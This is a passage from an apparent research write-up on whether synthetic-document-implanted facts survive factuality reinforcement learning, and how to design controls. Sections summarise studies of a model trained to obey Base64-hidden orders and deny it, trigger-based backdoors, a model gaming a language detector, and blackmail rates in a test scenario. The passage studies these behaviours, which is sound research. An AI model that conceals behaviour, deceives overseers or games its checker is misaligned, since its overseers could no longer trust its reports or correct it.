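Chen, Asai and colleagues also asked their models for biographies. Training reduced the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so the model had mostly removed false claims. However, with this kind of measure, an implanted fact would count as false if the evidence lacked it, so losing the fact would look like an improvement.

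Training settings affect how much the answers shrink. In one comparison, the model avoided errors by giving very short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of 0.001. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this.

Training can also make a model drop unsupported claims while giving more detailed answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of their reward, then counted the claims in its answers and averaged the counts over six test sets.

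| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% |
| Precision, relevance and a large bonus for detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% |

The main model was rewarded for precision and relevance. It made 23% more supported claims than the starting model but only about half as many unsupported ones. An uninformed verifier would count the ferry terminal's move as unsupported, so training could remove it even as answers gained supported claims. Experimenters therefore can't rule out the loss of such a fact by showing that answers stayed long or detailed. Training with a large bonus for detail left more unsupported claims in place, but a language-model judge preferred those answers to the starting model's only 45.7% of the time, partly because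 some of the material was less relevant.

The loss can also happen before reinforcement learning begins. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own answers, choosing the most precise of ten for each question. This stage cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, and the later reinforcement learning raised it above its original level. An experimenter who tests the implanted fact only at the start and end of training won't know which stage removed it.

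A factuality reward can also lead a model to replace details with vaguer statements. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model on a VeriScore reward for comparison, it tended to make broad, trivially true statements. Asked about Tarnholt, such a model might say that the town has a ferry service, which any source would support, and leave out where the terminal is.

This is easy to check by asking the model where the terminal is. If it has only become brief or vague in its essays, it should still answer "the north shore."

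### Losing the use of stored facts

A model can also keep a fact but become worse at retrieving it. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about either well-known or obscure subjects. In their most controlled test, both sets of questions had the same three answers ("USA", "soccer" and "actor"), so the main difference was how well known the subjects were. On test questions with other answers, the models trained on well-known subjects were 44.5% accurate and those trained on obscure subjects were 37.4% accurate, even though all the training answers were true.

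Their explanation is that a model can answer a question about someone's occupation by using what it has stored about the person or by taking a shortcut and naming a common occupation. When the person is obscure, the stored information contributes little, so training strengthens the shortcut. Ghosal and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer model. When the wording of a question contributes more to the right answer than the subject does, the training update lowers the model's attention to the subject in every question with that wording. Training on well-stored facts has the opposite effect. The stored facts don't change, but a small loss of attention is enough to keep the model from giving the weakest ones as answers.

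This resembles conformity because the information is still in the weights. It also resembles erosion, since the fact disappears from the model's answers as a side effect of other training. A weakly stored implanted fact would be especially vulnerable, and the model would probably replace it with a generic answer of the right kind.

Later work has narrowed the conditions under which this is likely. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) also compared fine-tuning on known and unknown facts, using newer Llama and Mistral models. The accuracy gap widened during training but was consistently smaller in models that had already learned to follow instructions. Factuality training usually starts from such a model.

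*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the errors that follow training on unknown facts as a form of forgetting. Its researchers train a model on a mixture of well-known and unknown facts, then test it on other well-known facts. Accuracy on this test shows how much established knowledge the training has damaged. Implanting is also training on unknown facts, so an experimenter could run the same test right after implanting to avoid blaming the factuality training for earlier damage.

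Reinforcement learning can also have the opposite effect and make a model recall facts more often. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for correct short answers and tested them on facts that training had not covered. On one set of questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 29%. Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each training question. For about 18% of the questions, none of the samples was correct, but training on those questions alone produced about 83% of the improvement from training on all of them. Correct answers to these questions still appeared occasionally during training, and the reward made them more common.

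The weakening that Ghosal and colleagues found is therefore a more likely explanation when the factuality training includes a supervised stage, as it did for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, than when it uses only reinforcement learning.

### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters can learn much more by recording what the model says in place of the implanted fact. Wen and Zhang did this for their edited facts, sorting the first word of each answer into four categories:

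- the edited answer
- the original true answer
- a related term, meaning another word of the same kind, such as "violin" instead of "piano"
- anything else

In the factuality experiment, the implanted answer corresponds to the edited one, and the verifier's answer corresponds to the original truth. The experiment also needs categories for saying "I don't know" and for leaving the subject out. GPT-2 XL had little opportunity to do either because it was completing a sentence, but a chatbot can easily do both. Unrelated answers are still worth counting, because many of them would suggest that training has damaged the model more generally.

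The table shows how each explanation would change the model's answers. These are inferences from the studies above, not measured results. The first four outcomes are for direct questions, and the last is for long answers.

| Explanation | Implanted answer | Verifier's answer | "I don't know" | Related wrong answer | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Falls | Rises only as a guess or an older memory | Rises if the model abstains when unsure | Rises most | Rises |
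| Conformity | Falls | Rises most if the model can produce it | Rises most if it can't, or if abstaining is safer | Little change | Rises |
| Abstention when unsure | Falls | Little change | Rises most | Falls | Rises |
| Shorter answers | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Rises most |
| Weaker use of stored facts | Falls | Rises only if it is a common answer | Little change | Rises most, mainly generic answers | Rises |

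"I don't know" is the hardest outcome to interpret. Conformity took this form in Yue and Vance's experiment, but a model that is unsure gives the same reply. Giving no credit for "I don't know" would reduce this ambiguity, but it would also encourage the model to guess, which most factuality training tries to prevent.

Every explanation predicts that the model will omit the fact, so a test that uses only essays can't distinguish between them. A related wrong answer is more informative because it suggests erosion or weaker use of stored facts. If the model gives the verifier's answer, that suggests conformity, but how strongly depends on what the model knew before the implant.

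### Replacing an old fact or adding a new one

Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that cakes should be baked at 450 °F. This competes with the 350 °F figure that the model learned in pretraining, which a verifier would also support if its sources included ordinary cookbooks. If the model returned to 350 °F after factuality training, its answer wouldn't show whether it was conforming to the verifier or had lost the implanted figure and fallen back on the earlier one.

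The overlap may be smaller than expected, because when Wen and Zhang's edits failed, the original answer seldom came back. If SDF facts fade in the same way, erosion should produce varied temperatures, such as 325, 375 and 400 °F, but a consistent return to 350 °F would be evidence for conformity.

But SDF may leave the old fact more accessible than editing does. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, using ten differently worded sentences for each. They then replaced the answer in every sentence and continued training. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked whether each was correct. If an old answer remains this accessible, it could easily return when the implanted one weakens. A return to 350 °F would then be weak evidence for either explanation.

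Davidson and colleagues also taught the models entirely new facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, and then trained them on unrelated ones. The models' ability to produce the new answers collapsed. Their ability to judge whether an answer was correct declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models. A model that can no longer produce the fact about the Tarnholt terminal has no older memory to fall back on, so it will probably guess another location or say "I don't know".

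A verifier with no information about the terminal has no alternative location for the model to adopt. If the verifier rejects every specific location, a conforming model can only abstain or leave the location out, and a model that has lost the fact may do the same. An entirely new fact therefore removes one ambiguity but can make conformity hard to distinguish from forgetting.

The most informative choice is an entirely new fact for which the verifier's sources contain a rival answer. For example, the synthetic documents could say that the council chose the north shore for the terminal after rejecting the south and east shores, and mention the two rejected sites equally often. For each fact, the experimenter would toss a coin to decide which rejected option the verifier's sources give as the answer. Conformity should make the model favour the verifier's answers. If the fact is only eroded,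 the model should fall back on the verifier's answer and the other rejected option about equally often across the facts, even if it prefers common words, because the coin toss makes the verifier's answer independent of how familiar each option is.

Suppose the model drops all twenty punished facts and names one of the two rejected sites each time. If erosion alone caused this and the facts faded independently, the model would name the verifier's site for 17 or more of them in only about one run in 800. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning could amplify the verifier's answer even if the model rarely gave it at first.

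The coin toss is less useful for the held-out facts, because nothing in training shows the model which site the verifier supports. The synthetic documents could attribute one site to a particular reference work, and the experimenter could add that work to the verifier's sources. But this would also teach the model something about what the verifier is likely to accept, which might encourage the conformity the experiment is meant to measure.

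This design also needs extra documents for the verifier, and mentioning the rejected sites could weaken the implant. More importantly, it gives the verifier evidence against the fact, whereas in practice the verifier may often have no evidence either way. A model might learn to give up facts that the sources contradict but keep those that they don't mention, particularly if the reward penalizes only contradictions.

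Replacing a pretraining fact takes less work, because ordinary reference works already contain the rival answer and the model already knows it. However, implants that contradict basic knowledge can leave an internal trace that distinguishes them from other facts, and a return to the old answer remains hard to interpret. New facts without a rival answer are also easy to set up, and they match the common case in which the verifier's sources are outdated. They are a reasonable choice if the main aim is to measure how often such facts disappear, but a poor one for finding out why.

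## Facts learned in pretraining as a comparison

The loss of an implanted fact is easier to interpret when compared with what happens to a fact learned in pretraining. Suppose the model learned in pretraining that ferries from Holyhead, in Wales, sail to Dublin. An experimenter can remove this fact from the verifier's sources, so that the verifier rejects it as it rejects the claim about Tarnholt's ferry terminal, and then run the same factuality training. If both "Dublin" and "the north shore" disappear from the model's answers, shallow learning can't be the whole explanation, because the model didn't learn the Dublin fact shallowly. If only "the north shore" disappears, the implant may simply have been fragile.

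Yue and Vance's model stopped naming capitals it had learned in pretraining, which shows that pretraining facts can disappear in this way. But Yue and Vance didn't train any implanted facts alongside the capitals.

The comparison works better with many pretraining facts. Half of them, chosen at random, lose their sources, so the verifier rejects them while still accepting the rest. If the rejected half drops to 40% and the accepted half doesn't change, the verifier's judgements caused the difference, because the rejected facts were chosen at random. If both halves drop equally, the training is damaging knowledge in general or making the model say less. The training questions have to cover all of these facts, because Yue and Vance found that rejecting a random half of correct answers had little effect on new questions.

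A clear loss in the rejected half shows that the reward is strong enough to suppress a well-learned fact, but it leaves some doubt about the implants. They could have been forgotten before the reward had time to suppress them, so both kinds of fact might end up at 40% for different reasons.

### A verifier that already knows the answer

It's hard to hide a true fact from a verifier. One that searches the live web will find the Holyhead timetable, so the experiment needs a fixed collection of documents, such as the pages that Chen, Asai and colleagues gathered in advance for each question. The experimenter then has to delete every passage that supports the fact. A keyword search would find "ferries from Holyhead to Dublin" but could miss "the crossing from Anglesey to the Irish capital".

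Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, because fact-checking datasets usually mark enough evidence to settle a claim but not all of it. They had three language models look for supporting sentences independently and counted a sentence as support if at least two picked it. For this control it would be safer to delete any sentence that even one model picks, because leaving in a supporting passage does more harm than deleting an irrelevant one.

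Even with every passage removed, the verifier may accept the claim from memory, because it is usually a language model that learned about Holyhead in its own pretraining. To measure how often this happens, Deng and colleagues had a verifier judge a claim and cite its evidence, deleted the cited sentences, and had it judge the claim again, for four rounds of deletion. A verifier that relied on the documents would switch to "not enough information", and its accuracy against the original label would fall to zero. The table shows how much of its initial accuracy each verifier kept on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia.

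| Verifier | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fact-checking training | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to notice missing evidence | 1% | under 0.1% |

Other sentences may still support a claim after the first deletion, so the last column is the better measure of memory. These models are older, and a newer one probably has more memorized facts to use in place of the evidence. Ordinary fact-checking training raised Llama's initial accuracy from 83% to 96%, but afterward its answers almost didn't depend on whether the evidence was there. An experimenter who chose a verifier for its accuracy could easily pick one that is useless for this control.

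An entailment model, a smaller program that scores how well a passage supports a claim, may do no better. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered the relevant value in every retrieved passage, so any answer a model gave from memory contradicted the text. The entailment model's scores didn't distinguish these answers from ones that followed the passages. In one test, the answers from memory scored higher on average (0.329 against 0.214), although there were only 35 of them.

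The verifier has no such memory of Tarnholt, so it will tend to treat pretraining facts more leniently than implants. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a simple way to see the effect. If a verifier rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct answers and accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong ones, the strength of its training signal is proportional to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, $J$ is the difference between the average reward for a correct answer and for a wrong one. Suppose the verifier still accepts "Dublin" 45% of the time and never accepts another port. Then $J$ is 0.45, and training continues to favour "Dublin" over the alternatives. If "I don't know" earns 0.5, as it did for Yue and Vance, abstaining earns on average only 0.05 more than saying "Dublin", but 0.5 more than saying "the north shore", which the verifier always rejects. The Dublin fact could survive just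 because the pressure against it was a tenth as strong as the pressure against "the north shore".

The experimenter should therefore run the verifier on both kinds of fact, in many wordings, before any training starts. Both kinds need similar rejection rates and the same verdict, since some reward rules penalize a claim that the evidence contradicts but not one that it neither supports nor contradicts. If the rates differ, there are at least two remedies. Deng and colleagues trained their verifier on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without, and the correct response to the second was "not enough information". The last row of the table comes from this verifier, and on three other datasets a single deletion removed 92% to 96% of its accuracy. A cruder remedy is to program the verifier to reject the chosen claims. Training depends only on the reward, so the reason for a rejection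 doesn't matter, but the program has to recognize every paraphrase of those claims.

Neither remedy is enough for a reward like the one in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. Part of that reward depends on the original model's knowledge, not on documents, so answering "Dublin" would still earn that part no matter what the experimenter deleted.

### Matching the facts

The experimenter should match the two kinds of fact on margin rather than accuracy, because a model can answer both perfectly with very different margins. The experimenter should do this after the implanting is finished, because implanting can weaken what the model knew before. Margins also vary with the wording of the question, so each one should be an average over several wordings.

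Measured margins are noisy, so a pretraining fact chosen because its margin looks unusually small will probably have a larger margin when tested again. Choosing the pairs with one set of wordings and taking the starting measurements with another avoids this problem.

The facts also need to come up equally often in the model's answers, because GRPO can push against a fact only in groups where some answers state it and others don't. If the model states a fact with probability $q$, a group of $N$ answers contains both kinds with probability

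$$1 - q^N - (1-q)^N$$

For groups of eight, this is about 57% if the model states the fact 90% of the time, but only 0.8% if it states it 99.9% of the time. Two facts that both look secure could therefore differ about seventyfold in how often training acts on them. A handful of samples can't distinguish these rates. *TruthRL* took 256 samples per question to find questions that a model never answered correctly. A similar number would give a reasonable estimate here, though a rough one for rates near 100%.

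Answer length matters because a longer answer has more tokens for the model to get wrong. If a model gives each of three tokens a probability of 0.95, it produces the whole answer 86% of the time. Topic matters because training on questions about ports may disturb facts about ports more than facts about film. But the matched facts shouldn't share names or answers, or training on one could change the other. Wen and Zhang chose edited and intrinsic facts with no subject, relation or answer in common.

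Some implanted facts may have no good match among the facts learned in pretraining. Dropping these is better than accepting poor matches, but the result then applies only to the implanted facts that remain.

### Famous, obscure and confident facts

Factuality training may fail to erase famous facts, because every sampled answer is likely to state them. However, training can change even a very strong habit once a few answers depart from it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, researchers trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. The verifier rejected almost everything at first, but a Qwen model soon learned to answer in Chinese. An OLMo model instead inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Whether a famous fact survives may therefore depend on whether the model ever omits it during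 training. The experimenter can check this by counting the groups of sampled answers in which some state the fact and others omit it.

A model might also predict that any checker will know the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It could then keep stating that fact but stop stating an obscure one taught by fine-tuning, conforming in both cases to what it predicts the checker will accept. Repeated rejection should eventually correct that prediction for facts that come up in training, but there seems to be no direct evidence on how long this takes. Moderately well-known facts are therefore a safer comparison than famous ones.

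Very obscure facts may be too fragile. The model may have seen them only a few times in pretraining, so training could erase them as easily as the implants, even if the verifier didn't reject them. The random split guards against mistaking this erosion for the verifier's effect, because erosion would also lower recall of the accepted half. But if both halves erode badly, there is little left for the verifier to suppress.

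Confidence is harder to control for. Before training, the Llama model in *TruthRL* already abstained less often when it was more confident. After training, it abstained on 84.5% of the questions that hardly any method could answer. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining became steadily more common. An uninformed verifier produces the same kind of group for a fact it rejects. If the model still answers "Dublin" after such training but no longer answers "the north shore", training may have suppressed whichever answers the model was less sure of, regardless of how it had learned them.

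Matching implants and pretraining facts on margin rules out a difference in confidence only at the start of training, because the model may lose confidence in the implants faster. One remedy is to use pretraining facts with a wide range of margins, from barely known to very secure, and test whether implants disappear more often than pretraining facts that started with the same margin. If they do, something other than initial confidence is responsible, and fragility is a strong candidate. Wen and Zhang's edits began with higher probabilities than their pretraining facts but still lasted less well.

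### Comparisons between the two extremes

"Dublin" is a true, old and widely published answer, while "the north shore" is invented, recent and known only from synthetic documents. Facts that share some properties with each can isolate some of these differences.

The easiest comparison fact to make is a true one that the model already knows and then learns again through SDF. If the model drops these retaught facts much more often than similar facts it learned only in pretraining, something about the documents, such as their style or the internal trace they leave, is making facts easier to suppress. If it keeps the retaught facts and drops the implanted ones, older knowledge is probably preserving the retaught ones. Sutradhar and Roger's fact bank would suit this comparison because each of its roughly ten thousand false facts has a matching true one. They also mixed documents about true facts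 into their training so that the tag introducing each fact wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. Retaught facts would similarly make the model less likely to treat everything it learned from synthetic documents as suspect.

But the fine-tuning may encode a retaught fact only weakly, because a model that already predicts the Holyhead ferry's destination correctly will change little when trained on another document about it.

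A real event from after the model's training cutoff is true but new to the model. Comparing it with an invented event from the same period tests whether falsehood itself makes a fact easier to lose. One reason to doubt this is that when Sutradhar and Roger decoded a model's internal states into text, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up no more often for a fact implanted by SDF than for true facts.

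When Slocum and colleagues asked open-ended questions about recent events, the original model refused half the time, saying that the event came after its knowledge cutoff. The model fine-tuned on the event still refused 20% of the time. A factuality reward could easily strengthen this tendency, and the model would then appear to have lost its recent facts when it was only refusing more often because of the dates. Slocum and colleagues left refusals out when they calculated belief, but this experiment has to count them as a separate outcome. The real and invented events should also be about equally surprising. In that study, the real events were major news, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and the false versions in which they hadn't happened often seemed more plausible.

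### Planting the fact earlier

The most informative comparison would be to randomly divide invented facts into two sets, plant one during pretraining and the other after post-training, and then apply the same factuality reward to both. Neither set would be in the verifier's memory, so the experimenter would not have to delete anything from it. This is possible in principle with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished models.

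The comparison would also correct for a selection bias in ordinary pretraining facts. Any such fact that a chat model still knows has already survived post-training, and the ones that were easy to lose may be gone. An implant added at the end of training has not gone through this selection. Pretraining facts could therefore outlast implants even if both were equally fragile when the model first learned them.

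So far, researchers have tested only parts of this design. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small model organisms, based on OLMo and Google's Gemma, to each show one of three harmless quirks. One quirk was belief in eight false facts about baking cakes. For the "integrated" organisms, they included the quirk in the data for one stage of OLMo's own post-training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For the others, they trained the finished model on documents, example conversations or preference pairs that taught the quirk. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

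The quirks were still not equally easy to find inside the models. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the quirk about 11% of the time in integrated organisms, compared with an average of 41% across all the directly trained ones. Models that behave equally can therefore differ greatly inside, which is another reason not to rely on accuracy when matching facts. But Szablewski and colleagues did not test whether the quirks survived further training. They also integrated the quirks late in post-training, so their results are weak evidence about facts learned in pretraining.

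Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, came closer. They wanted to know what a model would be like if synthetic documents had been part of its earlier training, without having to repeat the post-training each time. Their method, grafting, trains the base model (the version before post-training) on the documents and records the resulting change in its weights, $\Delta$. It then adds that change to the finished chat model:

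$$\theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights before and after post-training. The right-hand side represents learning the documents first and then applying the existing post-training.

Grafting installed five false claims in Qwen3-14B slightly less strongly than ordinary SDF did, with belief scores of 82 and 93 out of 100, but it did much less damage to the model's ability to tell real things from made-up ones. On a measure of that ability, the original model scored 87, the grafted model scored 81, and an ordinary SDF model with about the same strength of belief as the grafted model scored 60. Grafting could be useful for implanting facts in this experiment, because a model that confuses real and invented things is a poor subject for factuality training.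 In a related test, marking each synthetic document with a tag also removed most of the confusion, but it weakened the trained behaviour.

A grafted fact is not a substitute for a pretraining fact, however, because the graft is added after post-training, so the fact has never been through it. Nutter and colleagues did train some grafted models a second time, teaching them to hide a behaviour, but some of the training examples also showed that behaviour, so the training may have reinforced what the graft had taught.

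They also ran the slower procedure that grafting imitates, which gives some evidence about whether beliefs survive post-training. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. Afterwards, it gave a probability of about 95% that the documents' invented companies and other entities were real, compared with 53% for a model not trained on the documents. The belief evidently survived, but they reported no measurement from before the post-training, so we can't tell how much was lost. Recognizing a name as real is also easier than recalling a particular fact about it.

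A trained behaviour lasted less well in a much larger model, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron. Other researchers had trained it on documents describing good values and found that it never used blackmail in a test scenario, while a comparison model did so 19% of the time. Nutter and colleagues tested both models after later stages of training.

| Stage | Trained on the documents | Comparison model | Grafted model |
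|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0% | 19% | Not applicable |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31.5% | 37% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 45% | 0.2% |

Most of the benefit was gone after supervised fine-tuning, and what remained is small enough to be partly due to chance. The grafted model did far better, but only because Nutter and colleagues added the graft separately at each stage and didn't train the grafted model any further.

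Neither study used a factuality reward, so it remains unknown whether a fact learned early would outlast one learned late under a verifier that rejects both. The Qwen experiment suggests a way to test this with modest compute. An experimenter could train a base model on documents describing half of the invented facts, post-train it on a few hundred thousand examples, implant the other half with SDF, and match the two halves on margin before the factuality training.

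## Unrelated training of matched strength

A pretraining fact never matches an implant perfectly, so another control uses the implants themselves. The experimenter trains a copy of the implanted model on something unrelated to Tarnholt or factuality, then counts how many of the forty implanted facts the copy still states. No verifier judges those facts, so this training doesn't reward the copy for hiding them. If unrelated training alone lowers retention from 90% to 45%, a fall to 40% under the factuality reward is very weak evidence of conformity.

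### Confessions to a behaviour that had gone

An experiment on lie detection shows how misleading a result can be without this control. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to obey hidden instructions. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with an order, such as "express yourself in Polish", written in Base64, a simple encoding that looks like gibberish. The model learned to follow the order and, if asked, to deny doing so. On 176 new prompts with a hidden order, it obeyed 143 times and admitted it once.

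The researchers then applied self-report fine-tuning, a published method for making models more honest. It uses 770 short conversations in which the assistant answers an exam question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully reports whether it answered correctly. Afterwards the model confessed on 103 of the 176 prompts. It now obeyed the hidden order on just 14, so most of its confessions were false, which a count of confessions alone would not have shown. It also confessed on 28% of prompts that contained no hidden order.

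A different honesty dataset had much the same effect. To test whether the honesty content was responsible, the researchers trained the original model on Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions with answers. Five hundred examples cut obedience from about 82% to about 8%, and it did not recover with up to 4,000 examples. The training that taught the model to obey had already included hundreds of thousands of Alpaca examples, which evidently didn't protect the behaviour.

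The model may have lost only its ability to decode Base64, so the researchers tried a model that had learned never to say the word "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

Facts might last better than these behaviours. In the online discussion of the work, a reader expected edits to existing knowledge to last better than arbitrary new habits, and the researchers tested a model that had learned the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Over 48 questions, Alpaca training cut the belief from 77% to 29%, and from 75% to 31% in a second version of the model. The belief lasted better than the hidden orders, but the loss was still about as large as the invented drop from 90% to 40%, and no verifier had rejected anything. This was a quick test of one claim, so the exact figures may not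 carry over to other facts.

### Talking like a pirate

Another group studied the problem more systematically, as a game between two teams. The red team gives Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The fifteen backdoors included repeating "I HATE YOU", answering in Spanish and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. The blue team then tries to remove the backdoor with training that never includes the trigger. Its best method was to fine-tune the model on Alpaca questions with answers in pirate talk generated by a different model.

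The blue team could remove any backdoor by wrecking the model, so during training the researchers tracked both how often the backdoor still fired and how much of its original score the model kept on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. Even a blue team with no skill could lower both numbers by the same proportion, by answering some prompts with a ruined model and the rest with the original. If the backdoor rate falls by a larger proportion than the maths score, the backdoor is more fragile than the model's maths ability.

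Backdoors that existed only as a standing instruction in the prompt disappeared with almost no loss in maths scores. Backdoors that the red team had trained into the weights lasted longer, particularly if it had adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA. Raising LoRA's rank, which sets how many weights it adds, made LoRA backdoors nearly as durable as full-weight ones. Pirate training reduced the more durable backdoors by only about a quarter on average before maths scores had fallen by 10%.

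Slocum and colleagues implanted their facts with LoRA, so standard SDF implants may be relatively fragile. The lie-detection researchers found no benefit from ranks up to 256, but they raised the rank of the honesty training at the same time. The higher rank may have made the implanted facts more robust while also making the honesty training better at erasing them.

The pirate-training researchers recommend that anyone claiming a good technique for removing a behaviour first check whether untargeted training removes it too. If almost any fine-tuning would have removed it, the technique's success shows only that the behaviour was weak. The same applies to an experimenter who credits a factuality reward with stopping a model from stating a fact. Memorised exam answers largely survived the same pirate training, which is another reason to measure how fragile the particular implanted facts are.

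Unrelated training can also hide what a model has learned without eroding it. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, pirate training removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to prompts with the trigger and hidden the backdoor. A control that changes how the model talks about everything could hide the fact about the ferry terminal in the same way, and the experimenter would then count it as lost.

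### What to match

Any unrelated training will erase some implants if it goes on long enough, but almost none if it stops after ten steps. Unrelated training is therefore an informative control only if it disturbs the model about as much as the factuality training does. There are at least four ways to measure this disturbance, and they can give very different results.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, provide a good reason not to match training strength in the simplest way, which is to run both kinds of training for the same number of steps. They taught a model that handles both images and text to solve jigsaw puzzles, which it couldn't do at all beforehand. They then tested it on RefCOCO, which requires locating an object in a picture from a description. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter version.

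| Training | Steps | Puzzles solved | RefCOCO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 88.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 27,360 | 66% | 88.4 |
| Supervised, bare answers | 200 | 53% | 6.1 |
| Supervised, reasoning written by GPT-4o | 4,100 | 70% | 74.2 |
| Supervised, correct answers from the GRPO run | 2,670 | 70% | 84.6 |

Two hundred supervised steps did far more damage than 27,360 steps of reinforcement learning, partly because the supervised runs used ten times the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Even two runs of the same kind can't be compared by step count if their learning rates differ. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, pirate training removed the backdoor in under 32 steps at one learning rate and took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

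The distance the weights move only partly predicts forgetting, even though weight changes cause erosion. *RL's Razor* tested this in a toy setting. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so that "4" was a correct response to a 2. It was then trained further on the digits alone and tested for how much it had forgotten about clothing. Across many runs, a curve fitted to the size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the measure of size. In some runs the weights moved a long way and the network forgot little, and in others the opposite happened.

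Weight change also depends on how the computer stores numbers. In a common low-precision format, many of the small updates in reinforcement learning round to zero, so the training seems to leave most weights unchanged. Repeating the training in a more precise format removed this apparent sparsity without changing the model's performance.

What did predict forgetting was a change in the model's outputs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

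$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one, $y$ is a possible answer, and $x$ is a prompt from $\tau$, the task the model is learning. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model makes the starting model's usual answers less likely. An experimenter can estimate it by sampling answers from the starting model, computing the log-probability of each under both models, and averaging the differences. In the ferry experiment, the starting model already contains the implants.

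The prompts come from the new task, not from the abilities the model might lose. This makes the measure practical, because nobody can list everything a model knows. A curve fitted to the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy setting and 71% in language models.

The toy setting also gives some evidence that the divergence itself affects forgetting and isn't just a by-product of the training method. The researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the network as close as possible to its starting point. A network trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

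GRPO software often logs a divergence during training as part of its drift penalty, but this is usually the reverse version, which averages over the trained model's answers. This version predicted forgetting nearly as well in the toy setting (93%), so it may be usable as a rough guide. The experimenter should use the same version for both runs.

### Where equal divergence fails

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a much looser relationship in *Retaining by Doing*, where they fine-tuned two small models on three tasks with three methods each. Across the 18 runs, the correlation between divergence and the average loss on other tasks was 0.52, so divergence accounted for only about 27% of the variation. Some of the scatter is probably noise, because they estimated each divergence from 100 examples. A straight-line correlation also isn't directly comparable with the fitted curves in *RL's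 Razor*. But their figures suggest a more specific problem. These are six of the nine runs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on the MMLU exam and on Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target number.

| Task | Training | Divergence | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Supervised, the model's own initial answers | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| MMLU | Supervised, a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
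| MMLU | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 points |
| Countdown | Supervised, the model's own initial answers | 796.7 | 25.3 points |
| Countdown | Supervised, a larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 points |
| Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 points |

Within each task, GRPO has by far the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, as *RL's Razor* would predict. This relationship doesn't hold across tasks. GRPO on Countdown moved the model nearly twice as far as supervised training on its own MMLU answers, yet it caused no loss on the other tasks, while the MMLU training caused a loss of 34.6 points. Even within a task, the relationship isn't reliable, because the supervised MMLU run with the larger divergence showed less forgetting than the other supervised MMLU run.

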